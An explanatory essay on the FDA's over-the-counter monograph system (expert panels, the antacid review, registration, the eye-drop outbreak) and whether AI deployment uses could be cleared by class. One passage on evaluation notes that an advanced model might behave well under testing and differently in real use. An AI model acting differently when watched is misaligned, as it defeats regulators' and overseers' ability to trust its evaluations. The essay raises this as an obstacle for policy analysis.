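# Could the FDA's over-the-counter drug monograph system be adapted to clear classes of AI uses in advance?

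## What a drug monograph is, and what clearing AI uses by class would mean

An over-the-counter (OTC) drug monograph is a public rule that sets the conditions under which companies in the United States may sell a category of non-prescription drugs without individual approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues these rules for therapeutic categories such as antacids and sunscreens, and each one lists the active ingredients, doses, uses and label wording that the agency accepts. Most OTC drug products reach the market this way, according to *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. A similar system is appealing for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies now build AI into products far faster than any agency could examine them. A regulator could set the conditions for a use such as medical note-taking once, and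 every product that met them could go ahead. Whether that would work depends a good deal on why monographs work for drugs, starting with the legal ban on selling new drugs without approval.

### A ban with an exemption

In 1937 at least 73 people died after taking a liquid sulfanilamide medicine whose maker had used diethylene glycol, a poison, as the solvent. The company had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act required a company to submit safety data to the government before selling a "new drug", according to Guo, Kingham and Spangler's *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform*. The company did this in a new drug application (NDA), the file it submits to get one specific drug product approved. In 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused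 severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug works.

In this statute, "new" has little to do with a drug's age. A drug is not new if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe and effective for the use on its packaging, and if people have already used it widely enough or for long enough. Lawyers shorten the first part to GRASE, "generally recognized as safe and effective", and a drug with that status needs no NDA. The status covers only specific conditions of use, meaning the drug's ingredient, dose, form, purpose and labelling. An ingredient can therefore be GRASE at one dose for one complaint and still count as a new drug at a higher dose or for a different complaint.

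The exemption spares manufacturers from proving the same thing again for every brand, but it doesn't lower the standard for showing that a drug works. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the Supreme Court held that general recognition of effectiveness requires at least the substantial evidence that an NDA would require.

### Why the FDA turned to classes

The 1962 law left the FDA with a backlog of drugs that it had cleared for safety alone. From 1966, expert panels at the National Academy of Sciences reviewed them one at a time. Guo and colleagues report that the programme had covered 420 OTC drugs by 1972, while the FDA estimated that between 100,000 and 500,000 OTC products were on the market. The programme mainly reviewed prescription drugs, so its pace is only a rough guide, but at 70 OTC drugs a year, reviewing even 100,000 products would have taken about 1,400 years.

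The FDA also noticed that nearly all these products were mixtures of the same few substances. It estimated that there were about 200 active ingredients and eventually reviewed roughly 700. Even with 700 ingredients, 100,000 products meant more than 140 for each ingredient, and the same studies would be relevant to all the products in a therapeutic class.

The agency's other reasons were legal and practical. Manufacturers had challenged the one-at-a-time programme in court many times. Many older products also had a claim to "grandfather" protection under the 1938 or 1962 law, and the FDA would have had to litigate each claim separately. In the meantime, a protected product could have kept a false label while its competitors had to reformulate or relabel, and bad products would have stayed on sale for years. In January 1972 the FDA therefore proposed the OTC Drug Review, in which expert panels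 would judge ingredients and uses class by class and the agency would turn their findings into monographs.

When the FDA began the Review in 1972, the products were already on sale, mostly without an NDA, and the agency was trying to regulate an industry that had grown much faster than its oversight. In that respect, its position was closer to that of today's AI regulators than the usual picture of the FDA as a gatekeeper suggests.

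### One antacid tablet, two routes

Suppose a company wants to sell a chewable antacid tablet. If it files an NDA, it must normally run clinical trials, and Bodie notes that the FDA has typically read the law to require two adequate and well-controlled trials. FDA staff then examine whether the tablet is safe and effective, whether its label is appropriate, and whether the factory's methods will keep the tablet's strength and purity constant. They may also require a study of whether shoppers understand the label. If the FDA approves the application, the company may sell that one finished product.

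Under the monograph, the company runs none of these trials. It looks up the antacid monograph, picks an active ingredient and dose from it, copies the permitted uses and warnings onto the label, and starts selling. Bodie compares a monograph to a recipe. The company must still register with the FDA, list the drug and follow the agency's manufacturing standards, and FDA inspectors may later check that the tablet conforms. A rival can bring out a nearly identical tablet the next month on the same terms. To make a claim the monograph does not cover, the company must apply for an NDA or get the monograph changed. Since 2020, the FDA has made such changes by administrative order.

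The FDA makes the scientific judgement in both cases. It judges a product in an NDA, while for a monograph it has already judged the ingredients and their uses, and the company is responsible for making sure its product matches them.

### What the AI counterpart would clear

Applying this to AI requires some definitions, because "an AI" can mean several things. An AI model is the trained network, which can serve many products, such as a clinical note-drafting tool, a homework tutor and a programming assistant. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and interface that make it a product. A deployment use is a defined task for which a company offers an AI system to defined users in a defined setting. An example is drafting a clinic note from a recorded consultation for a doctor who will read and sign it.

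*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models that developers build for one specific task from models without one. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly define frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. General-purpose models are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. A model that can help a laboratory plan vaccine research may also be able to help somebody plan an attack with a pathogen. Misuse is less of a problem for OTC drugs, because a low potential for misuse is one of the criteria for selling a drug without a prescription.

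A monograph clears an active ingredient only for specific uses, so the closer match in AI is a system in a particular deployment use, rather than a model that experts have declared safe. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) supports this comparison, though it covers FDA-style regulation in general. It finds that the FDA's approach carries over best to applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and does its job. The institute doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance.

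Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this scheme, so this section describes the strongest version of it. Experts would choose a deployment use that is common and reasonably well understood, review the evidence on it, and publish conditions covering who may use the system and where, how accurate it must be on which tests, what safeguards it must have, what a human must check, and what the company must tell its users. Any company whose system met the conditions could then deploy it without asking permission. This is class clearance, permission given in advance to every product that meets stated conditions, as opposed to individual review, in which a regulator examines one product before it may be sold. The best argument for class clearance is the one that applied to over-the-counter drugs in 1972. A great many AI products rest on a small number of frontier models, so much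 of the evidence about a use would apply to all of them, and a regulator that reviewed them one at a time would never catch up. One weakness in the analogy is that a model may change from year to year, while an active ingredient stays the same substance.

### The missing ban

A larger, legal difficulty is that a monograph is an exemption from a general ban. Federal law prohibits a company from shipping a nonconforming OTC drug across state lines without an approved new drug application (NDA). Companies accept the monograph's restrictions because the alternative is a slow and very expensive application, or no sales.

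Most AI uses in the United States face no such ban. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA's power comes from controlling entry to the market and that AI companies face no equivalent control. They must obey existing law, but the authorities mostly enforce it after harm occurs. Some products, including medical devices, are exceptions. But for an ordinary note-taker, tutor or office assistant, a published set of conditions would give companies permission to do what they can already do.

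So the scheme needs something more, and one possibility is for Congress to prohibit certain AI uses unless the system either conforms to a monograph or passes individual review. It would be hard to decide how far the prohibition should reach. If it covered every use of AI, it would immediately catch an enormous number of harmless products, and the regulator would either need hundreds of monographs ready in advance or face a very long queue for individual review. A prohibition limited to a few sensitive uses looks much more workable, but class clearance would then matter only for those uses. *Legal Elements of an AI Regulatory Permit Program* (Higgins, 2022) describes an arrangement of this general kind, in which officials let AI systems into commerce only if they meet technical and other standards.

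The other possibility is to leave AI uses lawful and give conforming companies some other reward, such as protection from certain lawsuits. This would require far less of Congress. But a company with a bad product could ignore the conditions and keep selling it, which the maker of a nonconforming antacid cannot legally do.

### General and specific permits

Administrative lawyers distinguish specific permits from general ones. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit, and places permits on a spectrum between these two types. With a specific permit, the activity is forbidden until the agency has studied the applicant's case and approved it. With a general permit, the agency describes a category of activity in advance, and anyone within it may proceed unless the agency withdraws approval.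 Biber and Ruhl's standard example, which they also give in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, is that the US Army Corps of Engineers lets people fill in wetlands under certain circumstances without filing any paperwork.

An NDA is plainly a specific permit, but a monograph is harder to classify. Legally it works as an exemption, because a GRASE drug falls outside the definition of a new drug. In practice it works more like a general permit, because an agency writes the conditions, keeps a register and sends inspectors. Biber and Ruhl describe exemptions as safe harbours, meaning an agency cannot withdraw the exemption from a particular project that qualifies, whereas the terms of a general permit can include demands for information and closer scrutiny. Anyone designing class clearance for AI would probably want those powers.

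Biber and Ruhl also argue that general permits suit activities whose individual risks are small or similar, since reviewing each case would change little. Where harms are large and vary with the circumstances, case-by-case review is worth the effort. By that standard, a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to correct is a plausible candidate for a general permit, and an agent that acts unsupervised on a hospital's network is not. Even for suitable uses, a regulator would learn less about each product under class clearance, because specific permits force applicants to hand over information. The AI Now Institute regards the production of information as among the most valuable things the FDA does. The regulator could make up for the loss by writing reporting duties into the conditions, but too many would turn the general permit into a specific one.

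### The "FDA for AI" debate

Class clearance differs from the better-known idea of an "FDA for AI", which usually means approving each model before release. That would be like requiring a new drug application (NDA) for every frontier model. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, took up the idea on a podcast on 6 October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported for Entrepreneur in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton argued that a drug company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new medicine, which takes work costing about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. In what he called a guess, Hinton said things would get much worse within a year or two as AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) presents the proposal as mainly a change in the burden of proof. Developers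 now release a model and see what happens, and Hinton would have them show beforehand that it is safe.

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute had made a similar case at greater length in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She relies on the example of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who rejected thalidomide for lack of evidence when it was already on sale in dozens of other countries. She also acknowledges that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she names regulators' shrinking tolerance for risk as a key cause.

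Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer think the whole idea is a mistake. In R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), they argued that because every industry uses AI, an AI agency would end up regulating the entire economy, while the knowledge it needed was spread across dozens of existing agencies. They also argued that incumbents would help write the rules and use them against rivals, and that many assessments would be obsolete before they were finished because developers update their systems weekly or even daily. They wrote a second piece, Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, after Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been proven safe, like drugs. In it they noted that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many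 AI models last 10 to 15 months. They added that people die waiting for treatments that regulators delay, and that requiring prior approval for tools that generate speech may well be unconstitutional.

Several of these objections are weaker against class clearance. Separate expert groups could write the conditions for each use, inside the agencies that already know the field. A small company that can read and meet the conditions needs fewer lawyers than one that must argue its case, and Biber and Ruhl count lower fixed costs for small firms among the advantages of general permits. Chilson and Thierer themselves want policymakers to assess each application of AI separately, and a monograph would begin with that assessment. The constitutional objection would still apply to any default ban on tools that generate speech. There would also still be delay, because someone has to write a monograph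 before anyone can use it, and Bodie records that the FDA left some of its own unfinished for decades.

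## How expert panels sorted ingredients and uses

Outside experts on the FDA's panels did much of the early work on each drug monograph, which then went through several rounds of public comment. A regulator that wanted to clear AI uses by class would need a similar process, and the quality of its panels' decisions would be limited by the evidence available to them.

### From a call for data to a final rule

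Section 330.10 of the FDA's regulations, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), sets out the procedure. The commissioner first published a notice asking anyone with data on a category of drugs to send it in. Companies had to submit their labels, the quantities of each active ingredient, and animal and human studies of the ingredients separately, in combination, and in the finished product. A company with no controlled studies had to explain why it thought them unnecessary. The FDA also searched the literature and published the bibliography so people could see what was missing.

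The commissioner chose the members of the panel and its chair. Members had to be qualified experts, and some could come from lists submitted by professional, consumer and industry organisations. A panel met as often as it needed to and could consult anyone. It then wrote a report that sorted every ingredient, claim and other condition it had reviewed into three categories. Category I was for conditions under which a drug was generally recognised as safe and effective (GRASE) and truthfully labelled. Category II was for conditions that failed this standard. Category III was for conditions on which the panel had too little evidence to decide, and the panel could recommend further tests and how long to allow for them.

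The FDA published the full report with a proposed monograph, took comments for 90 days (originally 60), and then allowed 30 days for replies to those comments. It then issued a tentative final monograph, which reflected the agency's own view. Objectors could ask for a hearing, which the commissioner had to conduct in person. From 1981, companies also had 12 months to submit new data on anything the tentative version excluded. The last step was the final monograph, which opponents could challenge in court.

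The experts had a lot of freedom. Guo and colleagues quote Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel, speaking to a new panel on topical antibiotics on 26 July 1974. He wanted a "totally fresh, independent, objective view of this entire field", including advice on things the agency hadn't asked about. He told the members to concentrate on the science and medicine, and not to feel constrained by any legal boundaries they thought existed.

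The breadth of the panels' work caused a problem, because the FDA had also invited them to consider whether some prescription ingredients could be sold over the counter. They recommended only about 15 out of 1,000 ingredients for the change, but a lot of money was at stake. Manufacturers began selling some of these drugs without a prescription based on panel reports, and even informal panel discussions, before the FDA had decided anything. AI companies could easily act on a favourable remark at a panel meeting in the same way, without waiting for the regulator's decision.

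The FDA first planned a panel for each of 26 therapeutic categories but settled on 17. Guo and colleagues record that by the time the last report came out in 1983, the panels had held 508 meetings over 1,047 days and gone through some 20,000 volumes of data. The panels had reviewed about 722 active ingredients for about 1,454 uses. They gave 30% of the ingredients a favourable verdict (Category I) and put 34% in Category II and 36% in Category III, although most of the ingredients were already on sale. This averages roughly three-quarters of a meeting day per use, plus whatever reading the members did at home, which is very little expert time for a market of more than 300,000 products.

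### What counted as safe and effective

The panels and the commissioner had to apply the same standards, set out in paragraph (a)(4) of the regulation. A drug was safe if it had a low incidence of adverse reactions and significant side effects when sold with adequate directions and warnings, and a low potential for harm from abuse. Proof of safety had to include adequate tests and significant experience of people using the marketed drug. A drug was effective if it could reasonably be expected to give a significant proportion of the target population clinically significant relief of the type the label claims. Companies normally had to prove effectiveness with controlled clinical investigations. The FDA could waive that requirement if another method was adequate and such studies were either not reasonably applicable to the drug or not essential.

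Labels had to be truthful and give the uses, directions and warnings in terms that ordinary people, including those with low comprehension, were likely to read and understand when buying and using the drug. A product could combine active ingredients only if each contributed to the claimed effect, none made another less safe or effective, and the mixture made sense for a significant proportion of users.

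These standards don't require a drug to be harmless or to work for everybody. They leave the numbers to the experts, including how low a "low incidence" must be. An AI panel could borrow most of the wording, but it would have to decide for each use how many errors are too many.

"General recognition" sounds as if it should be enough for doctors to agree that a drug works. The company in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973) argued something close to this. It sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain, and the evidence it first gave the government's reviewers consisted of a list of literature references, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It wanted to establish general recognition from the testimony of physicians and the existing literature. The Supreme Court refused, in the opinion that FindLaw reproduces. Congress had concluded that the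 clinical impressions of practising doctors were not an adequate basis for judging effectiveness, so the "substantial evidence" behind general recognition had to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations. (The company did win a hearing on whether its evidence was good enough.)

FDA regulations required researchers conducting such an investigation to state their objectives, choose subjects and assign them to groups in a way that minimises bias, and compare the results with a control, such as a placebo or an established treatment. These requirements were well founded, because when the National Academy of Sciences panels assessed about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs, they found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence.

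The preference for published studies comes from the regulation, not from *Hynson*. Under the regulation, general recognition ordinarily rests on published studies, which unpublished ones may corroborate. According to Guo and colleagues, the FDA reasoned that published studies had faced public scrutiny and peer review, and that experts can hardly reach general recognition if the evidence behind it isn't generally available. An AI panel that followed both rules could not rely mainly on customer testimonials, surveys of satisfied users or a developer's unpublished test scores.

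### The antacid review

The first panel reviewed antacids. It first met on 22 February 1972, and the FDA printed its report in the Federal Register (1973). The panel had seven voting members, five of them physicians, with Franz Ingelfinger as chairman. Two non-voting representatives took part in all the discussions. A group of consumer organisations had named Annette Dickinson, and the Proprietary Association, a trade body for medicine makers, had nominated Joseph Pisani. About 50 companies submitted data on products including Alka-Seltzer, Tums and Maalox. The panel needed only five working meetings, totalling 12 days.

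Its measure of effectiveness was a bench test. A technician puts one dose in a beaker of hydrochloric acid at body temperature and stirs it for ten minutes. If the pH is then at least 3.5 (lower numbers mean more acid), the company may label the product an antacid. The technician then adds stronger acid for another five minutes to measure how much the dose can neutralise.

The panel derived the amount of acid in the beaker, 5 milliequivalents, from physiology. The fasting stomach of an ulcer patient holds about 3 milliequivalents and secretes about 2 more in 15 minutes, by which time most of the antacid has left. People without ulcers have about half as much acid, or 2.5 milliequivalents in total. If an antacid is 50% as efficient in the stomach as in a beaker, a dose must neutralise twice that, or 5 milliequivalents, in the beaker. The 50% assumption was generous, since the panel thought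 antacids were generally much less efficient. The panel was also generous in choosing pH 3.5 as the endpoint instead of the pH 4 that laboratories commonly used, because many antacids that seemed to relieve symptoms had little effect at pH 4.

The members knew that the test left out many factors, such as how fast a stomach empties and how well an antacid mixes with its contents. They thought the existing tests in people were too variable and laborious to require, and recommended that the FDA develop a better one within a period such as five years. They called even the evidence that stomach acid causes heartburn "far from conclusive". The panel's approach was much more relaxed than the language of *Hynson*. It accepted a proxy for relief because the mechanism was plausible, the products were fairly safe and the alternative was no common standard.

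On this basis it recommended 13 groups of ingredients, with limits and warnings where it saw a particular danger. It capped calcium carbonate at 8 grams a day because of the risk of kidney stones. It set the sodium limit for people aged 60 and over at half that for younger people, because hidden heart and kidney disease become more common with age.

The panel put nine ingredients in Category III, including charcoal, kaolin, pectin, alginic acid and simethicone. They neutralised little or no acid, and the evidence that they helped in some other way was inadequate. Alginic acid, for example, may form a layer that floats on top of the stomach's contents, but the studies were few, fragmentary and uncontrolled. Simethicone, which makes small gas bubbles merge into larger ones, had better support. Companies had submitted controlled studies in which it reduced gas pains after surgery, but the panel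 wanted good evidence from the ordinary conditions in which people take antacids, and there was little. The panel proposed to give manufacturers two years to produce the missing data and to let them keep selling during that time if they ran adequate tests. A court later found this arrangement unlawful. The FDA later accepted simethicone as a remedy for gas, though not as an antacid.

The panel was stricter about claims. Any suggestion that antacids directly help with nervous tension headaches, cold symptoms, morning sickness or excessive smoking went into Category II, because a link between these and stomach acid was unproven and unlikely. The panel put vaguer words such as "gas", "indigestion" and "upset stomach" in Category III until statistically valid clinical trials supported them. Companies could still promise relief from "heartburn", "sour stomach" and "acid indigestion".

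The panel rejected several products that combined an antacid with an anticholinergic, a type of drug that blocks certain nerve signals. It concluded that any such mixture would be either unsafe or ineffective, because a dose large enough to have a detectable effect was too toxic for people treating themselves, and nobody had shown that a safe dose did anything for the stomach. The panel would allow an antacid with aspirin for someone who had indigestion and a headache together, but not for indigestion alone, because aspirin can damage the stomach lining. An AI panel would need to distinguish between uses in the same way, for example between a system drafting a clinic note and the same system recommending a treatment.

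The FDA published the panel's report before evaluating it so that the public could comment first. FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Antacid Drug Products* dates the report's publication to 5 April 1973 and the tentative final monograph, which largely kept the panel's recommendations, to 12 November that year. After a hearing and a revision of the beaker test, the agency issued the final monograph on 4 June 1974, a little over two years after the panel first met.

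### What an AI panel would have to work with

The antacid panel reviewed a short list of familiar substances that people had taken for years. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) considered whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier models. They thought the most important obstacle was perhaps that AI evaluation is a poor match for the large samples and well-defined risks the FDA works with.

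Drug reviewers usually know where to look for harm. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard measurements of liver damage and statistical models of how often it occurs. Experts reviewing a frontier model may identify a harm but have no basis for estimating its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to imagine the harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell point to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

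Their argument concerns general-purpose models, and above all catastrophic risks. It is weaker for a panel reviewing one deployment use. A few doctors could probably write a decent list of what can go wrong when a system drafts a clinic note: an invented symptom, a missing allergy, a wrong dose, a remark attributed to the wrong person. Reviewers could then count these errors. If they check *n* notes and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 30,000 notes with no serious error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A popular tool would produce that many quickly, though paying clinicians to check them against the recordings would be expensive. The calculation assumes that the notes are independent and resemble the ones the system will write later, and it doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to look for.

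The panel would also need trials that it could compare. A regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Developers and their customers can change an AI system's behaviour by training it further or changing the software around the model, so two trials of "AI note-taking" may test quite different systems. Comparing them is even harder if one trial measured minutes saved and the other measured errors. Researchers have at least run trials of note-taking tools, but for a use with no published, controlled trials, a panel that followed the drug standard would have to choose Category III.

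Agreed tests may be the hardest part to adapt. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why tests of an AI model's behaviour can mislead. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score partly reflects memory. Training might also encourage an advanced model to behave well during tests and differently in real use, whereas a tablet reacts with acid the same way whether or not it is being tested. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, evaluation of frontier models was largely unstandardised. They suggested combining several methods, including studying a model's internal workings and running trials in realistic settings. Realistic trials matter for narrow uses too, because high scores on tidy, scripted consultations, like simethicone's results after surgery, may not carry over to ordinary use.

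Class clearance makes the problem of leaked questions worse. A monograph has to describe the test so that companies can check their own products, but developers can train their models on any public test. This didn't matter for antacids, since the only way to pass was to make something that neutralised acid. An AI regulator could publish the method and the pass mark while keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. But an independent laboratory would then have to test each product, which brings back some of the individual review that a monograph is supposed to avoid.

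Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles are permanent. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form, and it developed alongside pharmacology and statistics. An AI panel that put most uses in Category III wouldn't clear many products in its first few years, but it could still be worth having because it would tell researchers and companies which studies were missing.

### Could industry capture the panels?

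Chilson and Thierer's warning that incumbents would help write AI rules also applies to expert panels. In the drug review, manufacturers supplied much of the data, their organisations could nominate panel candidates, and a representative of their trade association attended the antacid panel's meetings. If only the largest AI developers can afford good trials, a panel that faithfully follows the evidence will tend to write conditions that suit those developers' products, even if nobody is corrupt.

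Experts without a stake would also be hard to find, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. This is less of a problem for a defined use. A panel on clinic notes would mainly need doctors, statisticians and specialists in medical records, and it could consult model developers without giving them a vote.

The usual reply to the charge of capture is that the panels only gave advice, and gave it largely in public. In the FDA's *Final Order for Antacid and Antiflatulent Products* (1974), the commissioner stressed that the decision was his alone and that he might disagree with a panel. The agency published the panel's full report and made the minutes available. About a month later it put the companies' data on public display, except where a company showed that the material was still confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation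 of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* (2016) contrasts this public process with the new drug application, which a company files confidentially. A competitor or a consumer group could check the panel's reasoning against the evidence and object before the rule became final.

The antacid panel, however, reached its conclusions in closed sessions. The FDA refused to release the transcripts, and a federal court upheld the refusal. The commissioner compared the panel to appeal judges, whose written opinion should be judged on its merits, whatever they said to each other beforehand. He added that the transcripts were incomplete because members also talked by telephone and over meals. His argument is a fair answer to someone who doubts that the science supports a monograph, but it is less satisfying to someone who suspects capture, because outsiders could see the panel's reasons but not who had persuaded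 whom.

The results offer some reassurance that the panels were not too lenient. The antacid panel rejected or questioned much of what companies printed on their labels, and across all the panels 70% of ingredients failed to reach Category I. But many of the products had so little evidence behind them that even a lenient panel might have rejected them.

AI panels would need stronger rules about data. Carpenter and Ezell report that many developers hesitate to share information about their models and that their disclosures are inconsistent and incomplete. A panel could refuse to rely on results that outsiders cannot inspect, which is close to what general recognition already requires for drugs. For clinic notes, though, the raw evidence is recordings of patients talking to their doctors, which no regulator could make public as the FDA did with the antacid files. Independent reviewers would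 have to examine the recordings under supervision and publish the error counts.

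## How a conforming product is sold without individual review

To sell a product under a monograph, a company must match it to the published conditions, tell the FDA about it, and keep making it properly. An AI regulator could copy most of these steps, but would probably want to know more about the makers before the first sale than the FDA usually does.

### From the recipe to the shelf

Suppose the maker of the chewable antacid tablet wants to use two active ingredients, calcium carbonate and magnesium hydroxide. The antacid monograph lists both. It allows mixtures of antacids as long as each one supplies at least 25% of the product's capacity to neutralise acid, so a company can't add a trace of an ingredient just to name it on the box. Mixtures with other kinds of drug face tighter limits. The company may add simethicone or a painkiller, but it must then market the product only to people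 who have both complaints at once. It may not add a sleep aid, even though night-time sleep aids have their own monograph, because the combination itself must be permitted.

The company has more freedom with flavourings, binders and other inactive ingredients. Bodie notes that these must be safe in the amounts used and must not interfere with the drug's effect, but the company generally doesn't have to pick them from a list.

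Next the company runs the beaker test itself on the finished tablets. One dose has to pass, and the company doesn't send the results to anyone. Other monographs also tie claims to measured performance. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an antiperspirant that reduces sweat by 20% over 24 hours may claim to work all day, a 30% reduction counts as "extra effectiveness", and no antiperspirant may claim to last longer than 24 hours.

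The factory then registers with the FDA, using a code for makers of monograph drugs, and lists the tablet along with its label. It also owes a yearly fee. According to *OTC Monograph Drug User Fee Amendments (OMUFA II)* (Dam and Faunce, 2026), the fee for fiscal year 2026 is $19,188, or $12,792 for a contract factory that makes drugs only for other companies to sell. Small firms get no discount. If a factory hasn't paid within 20 days of the due date, the FDA puts it on a public list, and every monograph drug it makes is legally misbranded, so they are all illegal to ship. The FDA aimed to raise about $16.9 million from these fees in 2026, the equivalent of 880 full fees.

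On the day of the first sale, these database entries may be all the FDA has on the tablet. It hasn't seen the beaker results, and it may never have visited the factory. Most of its information comes later. The company reports each year how much it has made, inspectors may visit to check the records and the production line, and the company must pass on reports of serious harm within 15 business days. The legal definition of an adverse event includes harm from overdose and abuse, and cases where the drug fails to work. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting that the product caused the harm, so companies have one less reason not to report.

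If something is wrong, the FDA can send a warning letter, block imports or ask for a recall, and with the Justice Department's help it can have products seized. It can't order a recall of most drugs, so it asked Congress for that power in its *Summary of FY 2024 Legislative Proposals*. It wrote that the great majority of companies agree to a recall when asked, but some delay for a long time or refuse.

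### One set of rules for fifty states

The main advantage for the company is avoiding an NDA, with its trials and wait. Congress added a second advantage in 1997. Section 379r of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *National uniformity for nonprescription drugs*, stops states from setting requirements for an OTC drug that are "different from or in addition to" the federal ones. It covers state regulation of the drug generally, including public warnings of any kind, and not just labels. The company can therefore sell the same box nationwide.

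States can still regulate pharmacies, enforce rules identical to the federal ones, and apply for an exemption to protect an important public interest such as children's safety. The federal government has 120 days to answer an application. Rules that voters passed by ballot before September 1997 also remain in force, and Packaging World's *OTC drug uniformity* identifies California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about carcinogens, as the only such rule.

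The protection is widest for drugs that have an approved application or a final FDA order declaring the conditions under which they are GRASE. For other OTC drugs, states lose only the power to set different rules on subjects that federal rules already cover. Section 379r does not affect state product liability law, so a customer injured by the tablet can still sue.

### The eye drops

A monograph sets the recipe for a drug, but a poorly run factory can follow that recipe and still make an unsafe product. In December 2022 the FDA joined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in investigating infections with a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that resisted most antibiotics and had not been reported in the United States before. Many of the patients had used EzriCare Artificial Tears, an OTC eye drop that Global Pharma Healthcare made in Tamil Nadu, India.

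The CDC's *Outbreak of Extensively Drug-resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa Associated with Artificial Tears* (2023) reports 81 patients with the outbreak strain in 18 states as of 15 May 2023. Fourteen lost vision, another four had an eyeball surgically removed, and four died within 30 days of giving a sample that contained the strain. Routine screening swabs identified 26 of the patients, some of whom may have carried the bacteria without being ill. Patients had used more than ten brands of artificial tears, but EzriCare's was the only one common to all four clusters in healthcare facilities, and laboratories found the strain in opened EzriCare bottles from several lots.

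FDA inspectors reached the factory on 20 February 2023, more than two weeks after the first recall. Agency records suggest that they had never been there before, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

The FDA's *Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited MARCS-CMS 657325* (2023), a warning letter to the company, reports that 18 batches of unopened drops were not sterile. The factory had filled every batch it sent to the United States with a machine running outside its design specifications, and it had no study showing that its sterilisation method worked. The bottles held many doses but no preservative, and the company had started selling them without testing whether the liquid could resist germs once a customer opened the bottle. It had also accepted its active ingredient based on a supplier's certificate, without checking the contents of the delivery. The FDA also demanded test results for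 any of the factory's other products at risk of containing diethylene glycol, the poison that killed the sulfanilamide patients in 1937.

The FDA (2024) sent a separate warning letter to EzriCare, which had commissioned the drops from the manufacturer. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA held EzriCare responsible in the letter for making sure that the drugs it distributed met manufacturing standards.

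Approved drugs are sometimes made in dirty factories too, so requiring an NDA might not have prevented the outbreak. But FDA reviewers would at least have examined how the company sterilised its eye drops before it could sell them.

In its 2024 budget proposals, the FDA asked Congress to close part of this gap. Manufacturers would have to give six months' notice before shipping their first drug without an approved application, so that the agency could decide whether to inspect first. A firm that already sold non-sterile drugs would have to give notice again before shipping its first sterile one. Citeline's *US FDA Wants Six-Month Premarket Notice Before Manufacturers’ First Monograph OTC Launches* linked the request to the eye-drop maker, but the FDA said more broadly that its recent focus on makers of drugs sold without applications had found a high rate of violations, especially at first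 inspections. That suggests the problems went well beyond one factory, though the FDA gave no figure, and inspectors probably choose the plants that worry them most.

The FDA repeated the request a year later in its *FY25 Legislative Proposals*. A table in Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026) shows that the request was missing from the next two budgets. Congress renewed the monograph fee programme in November 2025. Akin Gump's *An Overview of the Over-the-Counter Monograph Drug User Fee Amendments (OMUFA)* (2025) lists a supply chain study among the new law's provisions, but no notice requirement.

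### When companies write their own recipe

Food law involves even less oversight. A company needs FDA approval to add a new substance to food unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe for that use, a status known as GRAS. The legal wording resembles the drug rule, and the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that a company relying on scientific studies needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as approval would require. But a food company can judge for itself whether the substance is safe, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

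Congress created the exemption for ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) in 1958 with ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind. *What additives are in your food?* (Kim, 2026), a report for PBS, cites an estimate by the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, that about 99% of new food chemicals have reached the market through the exemption. Nobody has an exact number because companies don't have to report these chemicals. The report also describes tara flour, an ingredient that investigators eventually linked to a 2022 outbreak that put 133 people in hospital. The FDA decided only afterwards that the flour did not qualify as GRAS.

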